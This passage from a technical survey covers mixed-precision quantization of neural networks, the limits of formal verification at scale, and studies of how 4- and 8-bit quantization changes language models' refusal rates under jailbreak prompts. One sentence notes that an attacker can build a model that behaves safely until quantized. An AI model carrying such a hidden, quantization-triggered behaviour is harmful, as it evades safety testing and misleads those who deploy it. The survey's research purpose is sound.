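For a controller in a feedback loop, a certificate of this kind shows that the chosen action stays the same near one state, but not that the action is safe there. Sampling can certify only finitely many of the states the machine can reach. Even if it could certify the whole path in advance, the failure probabilities would add up across decisions.

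## What stops the methods at large networks with 4-bit and 8-bit layers

ARQ works on networks with millions of parameters because it certifies a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, without analysing the network itself. The usual ways of choosing between 4 and 8 bits for networks of that size measure accuracy and speed but don't prove anything about individual outputs.

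### How engineers choose the widths

A 50-layer network with four possible bit-widths for each layer's weights and four for its activations has 16⁵⁰ possible assignments (Akbulut, Shalby and colleagues, 2025, *InfoQ*), or about 10⁶⁰. Allowing only 4 and 8 bits still leaves 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰.

A common shortcut is to score each layer's sensitivity and give the more sensitive layers more bits. One such score uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss (the number that training minimizes). If rounding moves a weight by Δ and the loss has curvature h there, the loss rises by about ½hΔ². With Δ = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and by about 1 if it is 200. The trace of a layer's Hessian is the sum of these curvatures over all its weights.

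The full Hessian takes too much computation, so these methods leave out the terms that link different layers. Suppose rounding changes two layers by Δ₁ and Δ₂, and the loss rises by ½Δ₁² + ½Δ₂² + 0.9Δ₁Δ₂. If both changes are 0.1, the loss rises by 0.019, but if one of them is −0.1, the loss rises by only 0.001. Scoring the layers separately gives 0.01 in both cases.

Akbulut and colleagues start with every layer at 8 bits, lower one layer at a time, and score each change by estimating how much it alters the information that later layers carry about the image and about its correct label. With 50 layers and seven candidate widths, this takes 350 passes over a small set of images. An integer program then takes milliseconds to find the widths with the lowest total score within a budget. After retraining, ResNet-50 reached 77.03% on ImageNet with its weights compressed 12.2 times, compared with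 77.37% before. A Hessian-based method lost 1.5 points at the same compression. The score includes a layer's effect on later layers, but the program adds up scores measured one layer at a time, so it can also miss what happens when two layers lose bits together.

In *Adaptive Distribution-aware Quantization for Mixed-Precision Neural Networks*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a score that takes less computation, the sum of the squared gradients over a few batches of training images. Their ResNet-18 averaged 2.81 bits and reached 69.5% accuracy, or 71.5% when a larger network guided its training, compared with 70.9% at full precision. They kept the first and last layers at full precision.

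Jiang and Lyu measure the accuracy of a few dozen complete assignments instead. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the accuracy of the others, and then test the most promising ones. These are their results for VGG7, a seven-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with retraining:

| Assignment | Accuracy | Bit operations (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits everywhere | 87.72% | 7.10 |
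| 4 bits everywhere | 86.14% | 1.77 |
| 4 bits, but 8 in the first and last layers | 87.34% | 1.86 |
| Search over 1, 2, 4 and 8 bits | 87.74% | 2.73 |

Keeping the first and last layers at 8 bits recovers about three quarters of the lost accuracy with 5% more bit operations. The search recovers the rest but requires more computation.

Bit operations are a poor guide to speed. A W4A8 multiplication counts as 32 bit operations and a W8A8 multiplication as 64, but many processors extend the 4-bit number to 8 bits and use the same multiplier for both. When Jiang and Lyu limited ResNet-18 to 60% of the bit operations, a simulated accelerator still needed 72% of the clock cycles. They then trained a model to predict running time from measurements of single layers. When they limited the predicted time instead, the cycles fell to 58%, and accuracy was 71.31%, compared with 71.48% at 8 bits.

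All these methods optimize an average. Abushahla and colleagues write the general task as minimizing the mean loss on a test set under a storage limit, but the mean can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports that 6-bit weights lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points but changed 5.3% of its decisions, including 24.5% of its decisions on images close to a class boundary.

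### The size of the gap

The table lists the largest network in each proof method's main experiments. Some parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Method | Largest network | Bit-widths | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEBVerif, fast stage | 4 million parameters | 4–10, uniform | Error bound near one input | 5 min per task |
| QEBVerif, exact search | 670,000 | 4–10, uniform | Error bound near one input | Up to 1 h |
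| Zonotopes | 13,000 | 6–10, uniform | Error bound near one input | Under 1 s |
| Aster | 44,545 | Mixed, 10–32 fractional bits | Error bound over stated input ranges | 3 h 49 min |
| Nexus | 1,820 | Mixed, chosen by Aster | Safe for a limited time | 3–66 s |
| Control envelope and Daisy | 12,000 | Mixed, 29–42 | Safe for unlimited time | About 2 h |
| CEG4N (2022) | 20,000 | Mixed, 3–14, weights only | Same class as reference near chosen inputs | Minutes to hours |
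| Quadapter | 670,000 | Mixed, averaging 3–8, weights only | Local robustness | 20 min on average |
| CoMPAQt | 42,000 (fully connected) | 8–16, uniform | Same class as reference after correction, all inputs | 0.4–1.5 h per class |
| QVIP | 80,000 | 4–10, uniform | Local robustness | Up to 2 h |
| QA-IBP | Seven-layer image network | 8, uniform | Local robustness | Up to 20 s per image |
| ARQ | 25 million | Mixed, 4-bit budget | Robust vote, with 99.9% confidence | 72 h for the search |

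No row combines short mixed widths, integer activations and a worst-case proof.

*ProQuant* (2026) measures the speed of W4A8 on vision-language models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. The larger has about 750 times as many parameters as the largest network in QEBVerif's fast stage, 4,500 times as many as the largest in Quadapter and 120 times as many as the largest in ARQ. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) gives a still larger example, a language model with 14 billion parameters that shrinks from about 28 gigabytes to 10 with 4-bit weights.

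At 4 bits, QEBVerif's fast stage proved just one task in 150 on its largest network, because the bounds were already too loose. If that stage's running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, a 3-billion-parameter model would take about two and a half days per input region, so running time alone would not rule out a proof.

### Worst-case errors multiply

Suppose the absolute weights of every neuron add up to 3. For a neuron with 512 inputs, that means an average weight of only 0.006. Cutting a number off after six fractional bits can cause an error of up to 1/64, or 0.0156. In the worst case each later layer triples this error, so after nine further layers it reaches

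3⁹/64 ≈ 307

If all ten layers cut off their results in the same way, the total bound is about 461.

Extra fractional bits can offset this growth, but each tripling of the error requires log₂ 3, or about 1.6, more bits. In a 50-layer network with the same weight sums, offsetting the growth of the first layer's error would take about 78 extra bits.

Real errors are usually far smaller than the bound because they partly cancel. Suppose the 512 incoming errors are independent, equally likely to be positive or negative, and multiplied by weights of equal size. The typical error is then multiplied by 3/√512, or about 0.13, so it shrinks at every layer while the bound triples. The bound is still valid because this calculation does not rule out an input for which all the errors add together without canceling.

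### Ranges outgrow the format

Overflow is easy to rule out for a single sum. A signed 4-bit weight has a magnitude of at most 8 and a signed 8-bit activation at most 128, so 4,096 products add up to at most 4.2 million, well below the 2.1 billion that a 32-bit integer can hold. *LiquidGEMM* (2025), a program for multiplying W4A8 matrices on graphics processors, also converts the stored weights with a method designed not to overflow.

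The difficulty is that the computed ranges can grow with each layer. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the weight sums are again 3, interval arithmetic bounds the activations by 3 after the first layer and by 59,049 after the tenth. An unsigned 8-bit format that covers this range has steps of 232, so every activation below 116 rounds to zero.

If the activations stay below 10 in tests, a designer would choose steps of 0.04. The verifier must then allow for the hardware clamping a value of 59,049 to 10, which makes the error bound useless. Because Aster rules out clamping and the computed ranges were large, it found no assignment for VCAS.

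### Undecided neurons multiply the cases

An exact search can avoid these overestimates, but each neuron that the ranges leave undecided can double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Loose ranges leave more neurons undecided, so they also increase the number of cases the exact search may have to check.

Solvers skip most combinations in practice, but in the worst case doubling the number of processors only offsets one more undecided neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies to verification two existing techniques for splitting large models across processors. They can help when a network doesn't fit in one processor's memory, but they don't change how fast the number of combinations grows.

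Modelling every arithmetic operation makes the problem harder still. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general program verifiers on neural network code. They did best on single layers, activation functions and mathematical functions. On whole networks, they solved only a single-digit percentage of the tasks, all of them small.

### Operations that most encodings leave out

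*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) mainly studied 4-bit language models in which every group of 64 weights has its own scale and offset. These take up 32 bits per group, which raises the average from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight. A neuron with 2,048 inputs has 32 scales, whereas QEBVerif's definition has one format for all the weights in the network. Extending the definition to cover these scales should be fairly easy, because they are fixed before the network runs and a verifier could treat them as constants.

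Scales computed at run time are harder to encode. The device divides the largest activation in a layer by the largest integer in the format to get the step size. Suppose a layer has activations of 1.0 and 0.3 and uses signed 4-bit numbers, whose largest value is 7. The step is 0.143, so 0.3 rounds to 0.286. If the first activation rises to 1.3, the step becomes 0.186 and the second activation rounds to 0.371, although its exact value is still 0.3. Encoding this requires dividing one variable by another, which linear constraints cannot express directly.

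With some methods, the output for a prompt also depends on the other prompts processed with it in a batch. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method that also rounds the activations. Rearranging the batch changed some of the answers. In each of six models, the number of answers changed this way was between 57% and 119% of the number changed by quantization itself. Rounding the activations to 8 bits was enough to cause this, perhaps because it turns tiny floating-point differences into whole rounding steps. For such a method, a property of the form "for every x in X, N̂(x) lies in Y" would also have to hold for every possible set of other prompts in the batch.

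Language models also contain attention layers, which compare each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The softmax function turns the scores into shares, which are used to average the tokens' value vectors. Queries and keys both depend on the input, so their products are not linear. The softmax magnifies the uncertainty in the scores. If two tokens have equal scores but the verifier can bound each score only to within 1, either token's share could be anywhere between 12% and 88%. Normalization layers also divide one variable quantity by another, since they divide the activations by a measure of their overall size.

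Verification methods exist for transformers, the networks built from such layers, including the one in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). To cover a W4A8 language model, such a method would also have to model rounding, clamping and run-time scales. Among the experiments behind the table above, only ARQ's include attention, and ARQ needs no encoding.

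### Why language models are measured instead

Even a perfect verifier would need a property to verify, and there is no agreed description of which replies from a language model are safe. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ prompts of 100 tokens, though a set this large could still have a short description, as the set of images close to a given image does.

People disagree even about individual replies. Two annotators sorted 100 replies into four classes for Abbas and colleagues, and their agreement was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kaya's own labels matched an automatic judge's on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model.

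Researchers therefore measure how often a model refuses or complies:

- Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, asked two models 1,067 questions that they had selected as likely to call for a refusal.
- Abbas and colleagues gave 520 harmful instructions to eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.
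- Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were already in place. In the other, the models received jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a refusal, and began their own replies.
- *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) covers 11 models quantized with AWQ or GPTQ, two widely used 4-bit methods.
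- *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) gives results for the same two methods on English jailbreak prompts.

The table shows the changes from the original models in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more refusals or fewer harmful replies.

| Study | Model | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | – | −8.6 to +0.2 |
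| | Mistral-7B | – | −8.4 to −1.7 |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight small models | +10.2 in one, no significant change in seven | −18.5 to +1.2 |
| Kaya, forced start | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.7 | −6.2 |
| Kaya, jailbreak prompts | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.3 | +10.3 |
| *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy* | 11 quantized models | – | −12 to −68 in seven |
| *Critical Weight Protection* | Llama-3.1-8B | – | −4.6 and −2.6 |
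| | Gemma-7B | – | +0.5 and +0.7 |

The 4-bit versions shorten only the weights, so none of these results covers W4A8.

At 8 bits, individual answers can change even though the rates mostly stay the same. Kaya's 8-bit models had no significant shift with the forced start, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts.

At 4 bits, whether safety rises or falls depends on both the model and the method. QUIK, which keeps some important weights at higher precision, was the safest of three methods for Llama-3.1-8B and the least safe for Mistral-7B. A higher refusal rate isn't always an improvement. For example, Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.

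Kaya then investigated the cause of the two 4-bit shifts. Adding random errors of the same size to the weights, or shuffling the real rounding errors, changed the rates by close to zero on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them changed it almost in proportion. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model. The shift therefore depends on the particular rounding errors and cannot be predicted from the number of bits or a random-noise model. Kaya concludes that each quantized version needs its own comparison with the original.

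The losses of up to 68 points are hard to reconcile with the other results. The 68-point loss was for Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, where a standard measure of text quality also rose by 8.5 points. Abbas and colleagues found a change of only 0.4 points for the same model with a different 4-bit method, NF4. Differences in the quantization methods or in how refusals were detected could explain the gap.

Abbas and colleagues first used a keyword detector that found only a third of the refusals in their labelled sample, partly because one family of models wrote its refusals with a curved apostrophe that the keywords did not contain. When measured with a corrected detector, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits across the eight models. Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points after adjustment for human labels.

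Tests of reliability have the same problem. On a test of choosing a correct answer over an invented one, quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points or lowered it by 13.6, depending on whether Abbas and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers' text or had the model pick a letter. Multiple-choice tests can also miss unsafe behaviour. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original, but human raters judged only 59% of its open-ended answers safe, compared with 91% for the original.

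General ability usually declines less. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* reports that 4-bit weights lower scores by about one point on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and by up to four points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

The margin also matters in reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models to give better ones. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats rounding errors as bell-curve noise, as *QuantiBias* does. Under this assumption, a preference between two replies has a 16% chance of flipping when the gap between their scores equals the noise's standard deviation σ, and a 2.3% chance when the gap is 2σ. In tests on two reward models, about 96% to 98% of the flips occurred at gaps below 2σ. One of the models changed 2.68% of its decisions at 4 bits, while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points.

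An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it, so a model that passes a safety test at full precision may still be unsafe after quantization.

### Tighter bounds, protected layers and partial proofs

One way to slow the growth of error bounds is to measure all of a layer's errors together. *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2026) starts from a bound of the same form as Murray's:

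‖Δₗ‖ ≤ ‖Wₗ‖·‖Δₗ₋₁‖ + ‖Wₗ − W′ₗ‖·‖S′ₗ₋₁‖

Δₗ is the vector of errors after layer l, S′ₗ₋₁ is the vector of quantized values that enter the layer, and Wₗ and W′ₗ are the layer's original and quantized weights. The bars mean the Euclidean length of a vector or, for weights, the largest factor by which they can lengthen a vector.

Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds and subtracts those results to give 2a and 2b. If a and b are each off by at most 0.1, the error in 2a is at most 0.2. Bounding each neuron's error separately gives 0.2 after the first layer and 0.4 after the second. The Euclidean bound applies to the length of the error vector. It starts at 0.141 and reaches 0.283 after the second layer, because each layer multiplies that length by √2. This still overestimates the error in 2a, but by 0.083 instead of 0.2.

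The study then replaces the worst-case factors with ones that are likely to hold, allows each layer a small probability of exceeding its limit, and adds up these probabilities. The result keeps each layer's contribution separate, so it can guide the choice of bit-widths, but it is no longer a proof for every input.

Zonotopes keep the worst-case guarantee, but Debbas and colleagues found that they give tighter bounds than QEBVerif's fast stage only at small radii. Training a network so that simple bounds suffice has worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

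Protecting sensitive layers works well for accuracy, as the VGG7 results show, but it does less to tighten a worst-case bound. In the ten-layer example, four more fractional bits in the first layer reduce its share of the final bound from 307 to 19. The total falls only from 461 to 173, because the second layer alone contributes 102.

Protecting some weights by storing them at higher precision has not reliably preserved refusals either. With a forced start, Kaya's plain 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies 6.2 points more often than the original, and a version that stored some weights in 6 bits gave them 8.0 points more often. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that QUIK's protected weights may explain its good result on Llama, but the same protection did not prevent its poor result on Mistral.

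Proofs about one component are more practical. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) stores keys in 8 bits and values in 4. The system bounds the resulting error while the model runs and has a fallback for when quantized attention is not accurate enough. In a test of finding a fact hidden in a long text, the quantized version without certification succeeded in 5% to 10% of trials, compared with 39% to 66% for the original. The certified version matched the original at all three text lengths. On a wider set of tasks, it was at worst 6.9 points behind.

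Software can also check the mathematics behind such bounds. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) presents a theory of quantized networks. The proof checker Lean verified some of its results, while the others have only conventional proofs. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its stated assumptions, but someone still has to show that those assumptions describe the program running on the device.

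A bound on attention error must also be propagated through all the later layers before it can guarantee that even the next token stays the same. If the top token's lead does not meet the margin condition, the quantized model may produce a different token and then generate the rest of the reply from different text.
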